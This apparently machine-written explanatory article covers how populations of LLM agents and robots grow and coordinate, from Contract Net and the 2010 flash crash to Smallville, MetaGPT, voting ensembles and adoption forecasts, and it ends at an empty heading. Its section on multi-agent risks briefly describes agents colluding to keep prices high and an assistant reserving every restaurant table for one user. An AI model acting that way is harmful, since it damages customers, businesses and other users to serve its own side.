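# Large populations of AI agents and robots: why they are growing and the coordination problems they create

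## Software agents, robots and what coordination between them involves

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, adjusting each one to the results of earlier ones. Developers now usually build agents around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to input. Operators run these agents individually, in small teams and, increasingly, in groups of hundreds to tens of thousands. Related models also control some robots. When many agents or robots work on the same files, in the same market or on the same floor, the outcome depends both on how capable each one is and on how their actions fit together. Researchers call this the problem of coordination, and much of the vocabulary they use for it is older than language models.

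### The loop inside an LLM agent

For years people disagreed about what the word "agent" meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on one that he thinks engineers now share: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the software around the model can execute, such as a web search or a payment. The model only writes text, so it uses a tool by writing a request. The software executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop runs until it meets a stopping condition, such as the agent reaching its goal.

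*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in three equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which at the start contains only the task. It selects an action aₜ = π(hₜ), where π is the decision rule that the language model supplies. The environment returns an observation oₜ = E(aₜ). The software then appends both to the history, giving hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ) for the next step.

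Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four at seven on Friday. At first, the history contains only that request. The agent's first action is to query a restaurant's booking page, and the observation is that the restaurant is full until nine. The history now contains the request, the query and the reply, so the agent can try a different restaurant next. The agent stops when a restaurant confirms a table.

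The history is the agent's short-term memory. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a model can take in only a limited number of them at once. When the history exceeds that limit, the software has to cut some of it, so an agent on a long job can lose its early instructions or a message from another agent.

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternated between actions and short written passages of reasoning, such as "seven is impossible there, so try the place next door". The reasoning changes nothing in the outside world and only adds to the history. Yao and colleagues gave the model a simple tool for searching Wikipedia to answer questions that required several facts, then read 50 of its wrong answers. None of the failures came from invented facts, compared with 56% of failures when the model reasoned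 without any tool. But 47% were errors of reasoning, and the model often got stuck in a loop, repeating its previous thoughts and actions. The percentages are of historical interest only, since the model dates from 2022. Loops still matter because an agent that repeats a request a thousand times is a nuisance to everyone else who uses the same service.

### Which robots are "LLM-driven"

Robots also sense and act in a loop, but most do so without a language model. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. A typical example is a welding arm in a car factory, which repeats movements that an engineer has programmed and coordinates with the neighbouring arm essentially by following a timetable.

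Warehouses use mobile robots to carry shelves or parcels between stations, sometimes with hundreds sharing a floor. A central program assigns the trips and keeps the robots out of each other's way, and each robot mostly follows its orders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites automated warehouses as an example of a highly controlled system that avoids the most severe risks of many agents acting at once.

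A robot is "LLM-driven" only if its plans or movements come from a language model or from a model that combines language with images. In some of these robots, the model plans the actions and ordinary control software carries them out. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, simulate a household robot of this type. At each planning step, the model reads a summary of the objects the robot knows about and writes one of nine types of command, such as "Navigate" or "Pick", together with a place or an object. In other LLM-driven robots, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements.

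A robot's shape does not indicate how it is controlled. A humanoid, a robot with a roughly human upper body, may follow a fixed script or the hand movements of a remote operator, and a plain arm on a workbench may run a vision-language-action model. The number of robots in the world's factories is therefore a poor guide to the number of LLM-driven robots.

An LLM-driven robot runs a loop like the booking agent's, except that physical actions take time. In the simulation by Szlatincsán and colleagues, a single command usually takes many steps of the simulator's clock, during which the partner keeps moving. The robot's record may still show a cup on the table after the partner has carried it to the kitchen. The simulation executes every command perfectly, so outdated records are a problem even when nothing slips or breaks.

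### Teams, populations and ecosystems

A team is a group of agents that one operator has set up to do one task, such as 500 agents that a firm starts to check 500 contracts. A population is broader and includes all the agents or robots that can affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. An ecosystem is a population whose members have different owners, makers and goals. Two delivery robots from rival companies that meet in the same lift form a small ecosystem.

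Size is therefore a poor criterion. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems on a scale that runs from a single model through fixed teams of up to about a thousand agents to "ecological societies" of a million or more, and places its own platform at the top level. The platform stores its agents as dormant database entries and starts one only when a task calls for it, so keeping a million agents takes almost no resources. Dormant agents cannot interfere with one another. Coordination depends on how many agents are running and what they share, whether that is a database, a budget or a corridor.

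### Coordination as the management of dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, a definition that researchers on language-model agents still use. Coordination is therefore needed only when activities depend on each other, and the kind of dependency suggests ways to manage it.

Two activities often need the same limited resource. Malone and Crowston describe three workers who need one machine. The workers can queue, follow a schedule, ask a manager or bid for time on it. Three agents that need the same processor, or three robots that need the same charger, have the same options. Assigning tasks is a special case in which the limited resource is the time of whoever does the work.

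Other activities have to happen in a certain order. An agent that tests a program must wait until another agent has written it, so it needs at least a signal that the program is ready. The agent receiving the output must also be able to use it. If one agent reports lengths in inches and another reads them as centimetres, the result will be wrong even though both have done their jobs. Standards for screws and data formats solve this kind of problem.

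Timing causes subtler problems. Malone and Crowston mention two processes that update one bank balance at the same time. Suppose both read a balance of 100. One adds a deposit of 20 and stores 120, then the other adds a deposit of 50 and stores 150. The balance should be 170, but the first deposit has been lost even though both processes added correctly. Database designers prevent this by making the second process wait for the first to finish. Agents that edit a shared document and robots that reach for the same plate need a similar rule.

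Malone and Crowston wrote that computers differ from people in an important way, because a program module's incentives are usually easy to describe and a programmer controls them completely. This still fairly describes a well-built team, but not an ecosystem, where each agent acts for a different owner and no programmer controls the whole.

### Four topologies and the arithmetic of links

Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is the passing of messages, from coordination, which is the strategic direction of the work. Agents can exchange thousands of messages and still duplicate each other's work, while drivers can coordinate without any messages by keeping to the same side of the road. Designers still have to decide who may send messages to whom. This pattern is called the group's topology, and Kim and colleagues compare four of them.

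In an independent topology, the agents work separately and send their results to a program that only collects them. A centralised topology has an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines the results. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator. In a decentralised topology, any agent can message any other, and the agents typically debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid topology keeps the orchestrator but also lets some workers communicate directly with each other.

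Much of the difference comes from the number of possible links between agents. Each of n agents can link to n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every link twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents raises the number of possible links from 45 to 190.

| Topology | Who communicates with whom | Links for n workers | 10 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
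| Independent | each worker with a collecting program | n | 10 | 1,000 |
| Centralised | each worker with the orchestrator | n | 10 | 1,000 |
| Decentralised | every worker with every other | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 499,500 |
| Hybrid | each worker with the orchestrator, and some workers with each other | n plus the permitted pairs | 11 to 55 | 1,001 to 500,500 |

Communication between language-model agents is expensive because the receiver has to read every message and its owner pays by the token. If 1,000 agents each send one 100-token message to all the others, every agent has to read 99,900 tokens before it does any work, and the group reads almost 100 million. Repeated rounds multiply the cost. Kim and colleagues calculate that n agents taking k steps each need about n × k model calls when they work independently, and about d × n × k when they hold d rounds of debate.

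An orchestrator avoids the rapid growth in links between agents but becomes a bottleneck. If it takes ten seconds to read one report, it needs nearly three hours to read 1,000. It is also a single point of failure, because every worker is affected if it stops or misinterprets the task. Malone and Crowston report the same trade-off from mathematical models of computer networks and firms, in which centralised schemes had lower coordination costs than decentralised markets but were more vulnerable to the failure of a processor. Kim and colleagues tested all four topologies and found that which one gives better results depends heavily on the task.

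The table covers only messages. Agents in an "independent" topology never communicate, but they still depend on each other if they write to the same database, and a diagram of message links will not show that dependency. In an ecosystem, most dependencies may well be unplanned ones like this.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by the goals of the agents and by whether cooperation between them is desirable.

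Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but take incompatible actions. Agents have the same goal only if they win or lose together, so two agents competing for one prize do not qualify. The vanished deposit is a software example. Hammond and colleagues tested a driving example in a simulation with two language models. They trained one to pull to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to pull to the left, following Indian practice. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Because the experimenters created the conflict deliberately, the result does not estimate how often real vehicles would fail, but it does show that two drivers can each follow a sound rule and still block the road. A milder household example is a robot and its partner both setting off to fetch the same plate.

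Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome in which at least one party could have done better without making another worse off, so disagreement alone does not qualify. In their software example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one diner, but if many assistants do it, restaurants turn guests away and then have empty tables. Robots could conflict when two delivery machines from different companies meet at a narrow doorway. Each would save a few seconds by going first, so both drive in and neither gets through.

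Hammond and colleagues expect that better models will probably reduce miscoordination, because agents that communicate and reason well can agree on a plan. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may be more effective at causing harm.

Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else, usually in a setting that relies on competition. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite investigations that linked adoption to a 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors. These algorithms were much simpler than LLM agents. Such software can collude without a secret agreement. A program that adjusts prices by trial and error can settle on high prices because they are profitable as long as the rival's program keeps its prices high too. Robots could collude in the same way. Two competing fleets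 of self-driving taxis could each learn to leave cars parked when the other does, and passengers would wait longer and pay more.

Agents can also fail without any clash of plans or goals, because they are incompetent or easy to attack. Hammond and colleagues treat these weaknesses separately from the three types of failure. In a large population, many agents can share the same weakness. A thousand agents that run on one model may all misread a document in the same way, and if they do, asking a second agent to check the first will do little good.

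## 1980 to 2024: from bidding protocols to the first societies of language-model agents

Long before language models, computer science had a counterpart to Malone and Crowston's workers, who could bid for time on a shared machine. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules by which processors in a network could share work through announcements and bids, with no central program in charge. Each processor, or node, had too little information to solve the whole problem, and the nodes shared no memory, so they could communicate only through messages.

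### One manager and five contractors

Smith's example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have processing power but no sensors, and others have sensors but little processing power. The node that hands out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is its contractor. These roles are not permanent, and a contractor can become a manager as well by splitting its task and announcing the parts.

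The manager announces a task by sending out a short description of it, the conditions a bidder must meet, the details a bid should include and a deadline. Idle nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to the winner, which does the work and returns a report.

Both sides choose, and they can use different criteria. In the traffic network, a sensor node ranks the nearest manager highest because communication is easier over short distances. The manager selects sensors of several types, spread across its area. A central scheduler would need all this information, whereas here each node only has to evaluate the messages it receives.

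Suppose one manager needs one sensor node, and five contractors are idle and eligible. The manager broadcasts one announcement and receives five bids. It then sends one award and later receives one report, which makes eight messages. Small changes to the rules alter the count considerably:

| Arrangement with five contractors | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast announcement, all five bid | 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 | 8 |
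| No broadcast channel, so five separate announcements | 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 | 12 |
| Broadcast, but only two contractors meet the conditions | 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| Broadcast, and the manager also notifies the four losers | 1 + 5 + 1 + 4 + 1 | 12 |
| Manager already knows whom it wants: award, acceptance, report | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |

Smith chose not to notify losing bidders, because rejections would add a lot of traffic. The drawback is that a node with several bids outstanding has to honour all of them, so it may win two contracts and queue one while another node sits idle.

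With n bidders and a broadcast channel, one task takes n + 3 messages. Every task needs its own round, so 1,000 tasks with 1,000 bidders each would take about a million messages. Smith saw a related problem in busy networks, where managers keep announcing tasks that nobody is free to take. He proposed reversing the procedure, so that a node announces when it becomes idle and a manager sends it a waiting task directly.

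The protocol can also keep working when nodes fail. A manager that detects a failed contractor can announce the task again, and no single node's failure can block all negotiation. Smith's evidence came from a simulation, and he thought the method best suited to problems that split into fairly independent parts. The protocol doesn't check whether a bidder has the sensor it advertises, because all the nodes served one problem solver and were assumed to be honest.

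### Why a web of agents did not follow

Contract Net fixes the fields of a message but leaves most of their content to the designer. Two nodes can follow the protocol and still fail to cooperate if they interpret "area A" differently. This was manageable inside one laboratory's network but became a serious obstacle in the 1990s, when researchers wanted agents from different makers to work together.

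Their first answer was the agent communication language. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of these languages from KQML, an early example, to the standard that the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) issued in 1997 and 1998. Both languages drew on speech-act theory, the philosophical idea that people perform actions by speaking, such as promising or requesting. Every message therefore has a type, such as "request" or "inform". FIPA also specified formally when an agent may send each type and what effect the message should have. For instance, an agent should inform another of a price only if it believes the price is correct.

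A message's type identifies it as a request, but doesn't define terms in it such as "delivery" or "working day". To share those definitions, agents need a common ontology, a formal vocabulary for the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. In the Agentcities experiment, even agents that complied with the FIPA standard needed agreements outside it before they could work together. Petrova and colleagues also blame a mismatch between the web, where each request normally stands alone, and FIPA's agents, which held long dialogues where the meaning of a message depended on earlier ones.

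In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two co-authors proposed a different approach to the problem, the Semantic Web. Website owners would add machine-readable facts to their pages, and agents would combine the facts by logical inference. In the standard example, a patient's agent would read the clinic's opening hours and the doctor's specialty, compare them with the patient's diary and book an appointment.

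This required clinics to describe themselves in the same terms. If one clinic's "available" means that a slot is free and another's means that the doctor is in the building, even an agent that reasons perfectly will book the wrong thing. Clinics also had to write the annotations and keep them up to date long before there were enough useful agents to make the work worthwhile, and developers had little reason to build agents for a web with few annotations. Inference programs also worked badly on pages that contradicted each other. By 2006 Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the idea remained largely unrealised.

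Petrova and colleagues describe the main obstacle in one passage as a lack of incentives, since no business model covered the cost of annotation, and in another as agents that could not reason well enough to justify the effort. These explanations are compatible, though they imply different things about language models. A model that reads ordinary prose removes much of the annotation cost, but it does not ensure that two agents interpret the same sentence the same way.

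Parts of the project survived. By 2016, more than 31% of web pages carried annotations from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things like products and events. Search engines and similar services used these annotations, rather than personal agents negotiating with each other.

### What automated traders did to a shared market

Trading programs could interact without an elaborate vocabulary because an order consists of little more than a security, a quantity and a price. By 2010, programs with rival owners were sending orders to the same exchanges at great speed. They formed an ecosystem in the sense used here, and it failed publicly in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

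At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The contract's price fell 5.1% in the next 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*.

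The 9% rule shows how one program's trading can increase another's. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program tries to sell 2,700 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles to 60,000, it tries to sell 5,400, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the derivatives publication FOW, quotes the official finding that this kind of back-and-forth trading occurred. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

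At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), lists over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, with some shares trading for a penny and others for $100,000.

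Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders, whom many commentators blamed, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers at a price just before the price moved. In the later journal version, they report that these firms kept trading as they had on calmer days while prices fell. The combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries in the study never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

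The 2010 crash still matters for groups of LLM agents because no program had to malfunction to cause it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put 400 simulated traders based on language models into a crash of the same size. The traders that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 began with a faulty software update. The American broker was updating the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The software ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. The eighth still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no signal attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. As a result, the flag activated the new service on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

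Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight moved the function that counted completed shares in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost over $460 million.

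Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the software sending them. Before the market opened, 97 automatic e-mails mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account filling up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Other investors were also affected. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

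Neither event involved learning, language or much that anyone would call intelligence. The participants were fast and shared a market, and their owners could not see all of it or intervene in time. Crude measures worked, or would have worked, such as the exchange's pause and a position limit that actually stops orders.

### Twenty-five characters in a simulated town

Language models changed the field in 2023 by giving agents a common language that nobody had to specify. The best-known demonstration was *Generative Agents* (2023), in which researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 characters into Smallville, a simulated town resembling the computer game *The Sims*. Each character started with a one-paragraph description and had a home, an occupation and a few relationships. A language model produced the characters' actions and conversations.

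A model's input was too short for everything a character had seen, so the software stored every observation in a long list and retrieved a few entries whenever the character had to act. It gave each entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scaled recency, importance and relevance to between 0 and 1. Recency decayed with the time since the software had last retrieved the entry. The model rated importance, giving a low mark to brushing teeth and a high one to a divorce. Relevance measured how close the entry's meaning was to the current situation. So a character who met a friend in the café would retrieve a recent quarrel with that friend before last week's breakfast.

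Memory alone gave the characters only a record of separate incidents. In a process called reflection, the software prompted the model a few times a day to draw conclusions from recent memories, and stored those conclusions as new memories. The model might conclude from entries about hours spent in the library that a student was devoted to research. The model also planned each character's day, first in outline and then in shorter and shorter activities, which it could revise if something unexpected happened.

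The experimenters gave one character, the café owner Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, but they did not program any invitations. Over two simulated days, word of the party spread from Isabella to 12 others. She invited 12 characters, and five came. News of another character's campaign for mayor spread from one character to eight. Human judges also ranked the characters' interview answers for believability, and rated the full system above versions without reflection or planning.

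Five of the 12 characters invited to the party came, which is fairly good for an unscripted event but would be fairly poor for a coordination mechanism. Of the seven who didn't come, three said they had other engagements, and four had expressed interest but never added the party to their plans. Smallville also had a small shared-resource problem. A bathroom in the student dormitory had room for one person, but some characters entered while it was occupied, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several. The characters ran on a GPT-3.5 model and the whole town had one operator, so the experiment is best read as a historical demonstration that language models could keep up social interactions for two days.

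### Software teams with job titles

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) had agents build a product together, which Smallville's characters did not do. It gave copies of a language model the roles of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester in a small software company. A user typed one line describing a program, such as a simple game, and the agents worked on it in a fixed order.

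Earlier role-playing systems mostly let agents chat until they agreed. Hong and colleagues thought this spread errors, since each agent built on whatever the previous one had invented, so they made the agents exchange documents with required parts. The product manager agent wrote a list of requirements, and the architect agent turned it into a design with named files and interfaces. The agents placed their documents in a shared pool, and each read only the kinds its role needed. The engineer agent also ran its own code and fixed it when it failed.

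MetaGPT's design handles two of the dependencies in Malone and Crowston's scheme, the order of activities and the fit between one agent's output and another's input. It has no bidding because its designers assigned every task in advance. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, compared with the 67% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from teamwork. About four points came from running and correcting the code, which a single agent can also do. The team also made many more model calls than the single model, which had one attempt at each problem. HumanEval has long been too easy to distinguish good models, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

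### The arithmetic of voting

The simplest way to use many agents is to ask them all the same question and take the most common answer. This requires no roles, negotiation or messages between the agents, only a program that counts the answers. The reason to expect an improvement comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is right more often than any one of them, provided each is right more than half the time.

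Suppose each agent is right with probability p = 0.7 and there are two possible answers. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The general formula for an odd number n adds up the probabilities of every possible majority:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n agents are right. The same formula shows what happens when the agents are usually wrong:

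| Number of voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

The gain from majority voting depends on agents making their errors independently. If eleven agents are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Partly shared errors limit the gain too. Suppose that every agent is wrong on the same fifth of all questions, and that on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of any size can be right at most 80% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share errors in this way because they learned from the same data. Later experiments have measured the extent of these shared errors.

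Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested voting among up to 40 "agents" in *More Agents Is All You Need*. Each agent was usually another answer from the same model to the same question. For questions with a definite answer, the program picked the most frequent one. For code, where two answers are rarely identical, it picked the answer most similar to all the others. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached 59% with 15 samples, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 54% with one.

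Voting can help on such problems even when a model is right less than half the time, because the answers are numbers and the wrong ones tend to differ from each other. If 40% of the samples give the correct answer, 18, and the rest are spread over ten other numbers, 18 wins. But if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting selects the wrong answer. Extra samples therefore help with errors that vary between attempts, but not with gaps in the model's knowledge.

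The experiment is therefore good evidence for repeated sampling but provides little evidence about coordination. Of the four topologies, it used the purely independent one, so the agents had nothing to coordinate. Both Llama 2 models date from 2023, so the scores are only of historical interest.

### A thousand agents, then a million

In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the agents do build on each other's work. Their system, MacNet, arranges agents in a network of points joined by one-way links that form no loops. An agent at each point revises a piece of work, such as a program or a text, and an agent on each link criticises the work and instructs the agent at the next point. The agents pass on only the current version, not the conversation that produced it, because the full history would soon be too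 long for a model to read.

Putting agents on the links as well as the points makes their number grow fast. Linking every pair of 50 points takes 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 links. With one agent on each link and each point, the network needs 1,275 agents, which is how the system came to involve more than a thousand. The links fix the order of work, and each agent has to wait until the work reaches it, so the agents don't all work at once.

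Qian and colleagues reported that quality followed logistic growth as they added agents. A logistic curve has the form

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x stands for the size of the group, L is the ceiling, x₀ the size at which growth is fastest and k the steepness. Quality improves slowly in small groups, then quickly, and then levels off. They also found that irregular networks did better than regular ones, among them the fully linked mesh with its many agents.

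The result is weaker than the scaling laws that relate a language model's size to its performance, though readers often treated it as an equivalent law for agents. The curve came from a few benchmarks and from GPT-3.5, a model that made many errors for a critic to catch. The curve is also logistic, so it levels off, and beyond some size the owner pays for more agents and gains almost nothing. In tests in 2025 and 2026, adding agents made results worse on some tasks.

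In late 2024, *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated social networks modelled on X and Reddit, with up to a million users based on language models. These users could post, comment, follow and like, and a recommendation program chose what each of them saw. Each user had a probability of being active each hour, so only some acted at any one time. The simulation roughly reproduced how posts spread and how groups drift towards more extreme opinions. One test gave some comments an early dislike. Human users in an earlier experiment had tended to correct such unfair votes, but the simulated users were more inclined to join in.

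*Project Sid* (Altera, 2024) placed between ten and more than a thousand agents in the building game *Minecraft*. Each agent had to talk, move and remember at the same time, and early versions would promise one thing while doing another. Altera ran these functions in parallel and passed their information through a single decision module, so that speech and action matched. In groups of 30, agents took up occupations such as farmer and guard without being assigned them. In a simulation of 500 agents in several towns, 20 began as priests of a joke religion, and its vocabulary spread to others through conversation.

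Altera overstated this result by calling it progress towards an AI civilisation. The experimenters had told the priests to convert people, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about priests, farmers and elections. An agent that takes on a familiar role may be repeating a pattern from its training data, and it is hard to tell from a simulation whether the agent is doing this or responding to a need of the group. *OASIS* and *Project Sid* showed that the software could run populations of this size, but neither tested whether such populations could do useful work.

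### Expectations at the end of 2024

Larger groups did better in the published results. Voting raised scores, teams whose agents had job titles beat single models on programming problems, and MacNet's performance was still improving at the size where most teams stopped adding agents. Models were also becoming cheaper, so it was reasonable to expect developers to add more agents. Some robot teams also used language models, but they were small.

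In their survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about increasing the number of agents, either by fixing a larger team in advance or by letting the system add members as it works. They expected larger numbers to allow more specialised labour and more realistic simulations, but also to raise computing costs and make coordination harder, because messages would pass through a more complicated network and one agent's false statement could spread to many others.

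The experiments of 2023 and 2024 could not settle who was right. Most compared a group of agents to a single model that used far less computing power, and nearly all the groups had one operator, who could give every agent the same instructions and stop them all at once. None of the experiments resembled the market of May 2010, where the participants had different owners and real money was at stake.

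## 2025 and 2026: why agents and robots multiplied, and how many there are

In the latest annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Shipments of humanoid robots grew faster, though from a small base. By one count, manufacturers shipped more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The growth is real in both cases, but the most quoted numbers are forecasts, and estimates of humanoid shipments for the same six-month period differ by a factor of two.

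### Why operators run more agents

The longer an agent can work unattended, the more agents one person can run at once. Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to brief an agent and check its work. The programmer can keep one or two agents busy if each goes astray after five minutes, and about a dozen if each can work for an hour.

Small gains in reliability let agents complete much longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the job, it completes a 200-step task in 13% of attempts (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). At 99.9% per step, it completes 82%. Real agents do better than this because they notice and fix some of their mistakes, but the example shows why a modest improvement in a model can make a whole class of work feasible.

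The market research firm IDC predicts in *Agent Adoption* (2025) that by 2027 the world's 2,000 largest companies will use ten times as many agents and a thousand times as many tokens and software calls, or a hundred times as many per agent. The increase per agent could come from longer tasks, but also from longer documents or more checking.

Falling prices are another driver. IDC expects the cost of one agent action to fall by 87% by 2029, so the same budget would buy almost eight times as many actions. Total spending would still rise, to over $68 billion a year, because IDC expects agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day, at less than a tenth of a cent each. The total bill can still be large for users. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, repeats a McKinsey estimate that agent workflows need five to 30 times as much computing as chatbot queries.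 About 20% of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

Copying an agent costs almost nothing. Once one agent works, its owner can run a thousand copies without further training and pays only for the computing they use, though that cost can be hard to predict. When 32,000 employees of the network equipment maker Cisco began working with agents, the company did not know how many tokens they would need. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, Cisco now gives every manager a token budget, and managers can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost.

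A copied agent is useful only if it can reach the data and programs its job requires. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* describes a survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Salesforce, a business software company, and the consultancy Deloitte. The average organisation had 957 applications, and only 27% were integrated with each other. With standard connections, developers don't have to write a new link for every pairing of agent and application. Software makers also build agents into products that companies already use, so a company can acquire agents just by renewing its software. IDC expects over 40% of business applications to have built-in agents by 2027.

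Programming suits agents particularly well. An agent can run its code and read the error messages, so it finds many of its mistakes without help. Several agents can also work on separate copies of the same files, although someone must eventually merge the copies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of larger companies were scaling coding agents. Across companies of all sizes, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with these tools. Инк reports that Cisco wants 70% of its products to be written entirely by AI by the end of 2027.

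### Nobody has counted the agents

IDC projects that more than 1 billion agents will be in active use worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. This implies about 25 million in 2025. Both numbers come from IDC's model of adoption rather than a count of agents. The model covers agents inside applications, standalone agents, agents that customers configure with little or no code, and agents that companies build for themselves. In *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, an IDC slide presentation, Perilli (2026) expects standalone and customer-configured agents to dominate.

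IDC had earlier projected 1.3 billion agents by 2028, a figure that Microsoft sponsored and often quoted. Reaching it from 25 million in 2025 would require about 3.7-fold growth every year, compared with 2.5-fold for IDC's later forecast of 1 billion by 2029. IDC calls the later forecast the first release of a new model and may have changed what it counts, so the lower number does not show that adoption slowed.

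IDC's forecast of token use is also doubtful. A billion agents carrying out 217 billion actions a day would average 217 each, which is plausible. But IDC expects those actions to consume 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, or about 17 per action. An agent normally reads hundreds or thousands of tokens before it acts, so 17 can hardly be a number of tokens. The unit seems to mix tokens with calls to other software, and one call can involve thousands of tokens. The forecast is therefore of little use for estimating how much computing agents will need.

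The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as one agent. In the Salesforce and Deloitte survey, the average organisation with more than 1,000 employees used 12 agents and expected to have 20 by 2027. At 12 each, it would take about two million such organisations to reach 25 million agents. The respondents were probably counting kinds of agent, such as one for invoices and one for customer complaints, however many copies of each were running. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. If those are copies of a few programs, an IT manager answering the survey might have counted them as five. Registration figures for Moltbook, a social network for agents, are counts of accounts.

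The number of agents running at the same moment matters most for coordination, and it is the hardest number to obtain. It can rise from ten to ten thousand and fall back in an afternoon. Only the companies that run the agents or supply their models can see it, and they have published few figures.

### Surveys of adoption, and the case for slower growth

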